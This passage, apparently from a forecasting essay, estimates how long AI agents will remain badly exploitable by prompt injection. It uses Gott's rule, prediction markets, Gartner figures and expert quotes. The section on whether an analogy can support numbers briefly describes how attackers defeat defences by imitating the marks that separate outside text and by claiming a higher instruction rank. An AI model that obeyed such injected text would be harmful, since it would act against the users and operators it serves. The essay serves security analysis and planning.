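The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how long something will last from its age alone. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes his best-known example. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

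The argument assumes that the present is a random moment in a phenomenon's lifetime, so there is a 50% chance that it falls in the middle half of that lifetime. Prompt injection got its name in September 2022 and is now about 4.25 years old.

1. At the start of the middle half, a quarter of its life has passed and three quarters remain. The remaining time is three times its age, or 12.8 years.
2. At the end of the middle half, three quarters have passed and a quarter remains. The remaining time is a third of its age, or 1.4 years.

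The middle 50% range for its end therefore runs from about May 2028 to autumn 2039. The same assumption gives the chance of lasting at least s more years:

4.25 ÷ (4.25 + s).

The forecasts are 68% for the end of 2028, 46% for 2031 and 30% for 2036. All three are lower than those for a general assistant, but the 2036 figure is only four percentage points lower.

The agreement is weak support, because the method has a serious flaw. *Predicting future duration from present age: Revisiting a critical assessment of Gott's rule* (Caves, 2008) shows that the rule is correct for something of unknown age picked at random. Once you know the age, the prediction should depend on what you know about how long such things last. Caves offered Gott bets on six dogs, each over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each dog a 50% chance of reaching twice its age, and Caves offered him 2:1 odds to bet that it would.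 Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by 2008. Caves would use the rule only for something with no known time scale, but prompt injection has several, including the four histories and the time vendors take to release new models.

December 2026 isn't a random moment either. People are asking now because agents have just reached millions of users, so we are probably early in the period that matters. The result also depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from autumn 2026, when consumers began to adopt agents, makes the problem about three months old. The middle 50% range for its remaining life would then be one to nine months, which hardly anyone who has followed the failed defences would believe.

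### What other forecasters predict

A search for published forecasts, including on Metaculus, found no numerical estimate of how long typical agents will stay badly exploitable. The closest was Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, a play-money betting market on when a leading downloadable system will reliably resist both prompt injection and users who try to make it break its rules. Before 2026, traders put the chance at 51% by January 2027 and 83% by January 2030.

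These prices are compatible with the forecast for self-built agents, which gives an 84% chance that they will still be badly exploitable in January 2030, because the Manifold question needs only one resistant system to exist, while the forecast concerns the typical installation. Like the forecast, Manifold doesn't require perfect security, and it counts Linux, Chrome and Word as reliably secure. The prices still look too high. A system must have been out for a while to qualify, so one that met the January 2027 deadline would have to be available already, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro fall far short of the standard. The prices are also weak evidence because the market has seven traders and uses no real money.

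Other forecasts concern different events:

- In August, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on agents would exploit prompt injection or weak access controls. That share could rise even if the number of attacks fell.
- In its April forecast, Gartner expected 15% of companies' generative AI applications to have at least one major security incident a year by 2029, up from 3% in 2025. This covers every kind of incident, and growing use of agents could increase it even if each attack became harder.
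- Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* stood at 21% in April. It covers companies harmed by their own agents, so an accidental deletion would count.
- Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent forecasting record, 70%.

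OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that it expects to work on the problem for years. Agents could still become safe enough by 2031, as web browsers did without ever being fully secure.

In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison forecast in January that coding agents would suffer their first disaster within a year, and he compared it to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He admitted that he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months and that it never happens. By early December, this prediction hadn't come true either. His record is a reason not to infer the date of mass harm from the ease of an attack. RockCyber describes a similar mismatch. Prompt injection came only 12th in a set of 6,639 recorded incidents, although a survey of about 29 practitioners had ranked the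 risks quite differently.

### Can an analogy support numbers at all?

The most basic objection is that prompt injection can't be fixed, unlike the older weaknesses. Heaton (2026) argues this in *Prompt injection is not the new SQL injection*, on much the same grounds as the NCSC. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe how attackers get around each proposed remedy. Attackers include the marks that developers use to show where outside text begins and ends, and they claim the higher rank if the model is trained to rank instructions. On this view, adjusting the average lifetime of fixable problems only makes a guess look like a measurement, because that average can't show how long an unfixable problem will last.

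This objection is partly right. Applying the same adjustments to the uncertainty from four cases gives a range of 6% to 74% for a general assistant at the end of 2036. Even that range is too narrow, because the adjustments themselves could also be wrong. The estimate is too uncertain to support a decision that depends on whether the 2036 figure is 34% or 45%.

Memory overflows stopped being badly exploitable without a complete fix, so agents may not stay easy to hack even if prompt injection can't be fully fixed. Anyone who still expects them to stay easy to hack forever can give that outcome its own probability, as in the 20% example.

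A bank that plans to let customers' agents make payments in 2029 is already assuming something about how safe they will be by then, even if it refuses to give a number. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, argues for predictions that can be proved wrong and have probabilities attached, because vague ones let people forget how mistaken they were. A forecast that agents will stay exploitable "for years to come" would be true whether the problem ended in 2029 or 2060. Willison could see that his predictions had failed because he had given them dates.

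Removing any one adjustment leaves the 2028 figure for a general assistant between 75% and 87%, so a plan for the next two years should assume that these agents will still be easy to hack. The 2036 figure depends more on disputed assumptions. It ranges from 24% to 49%, and assuming that researchers will find a fix as quickly as they did for earlier platforms lowers it the most.
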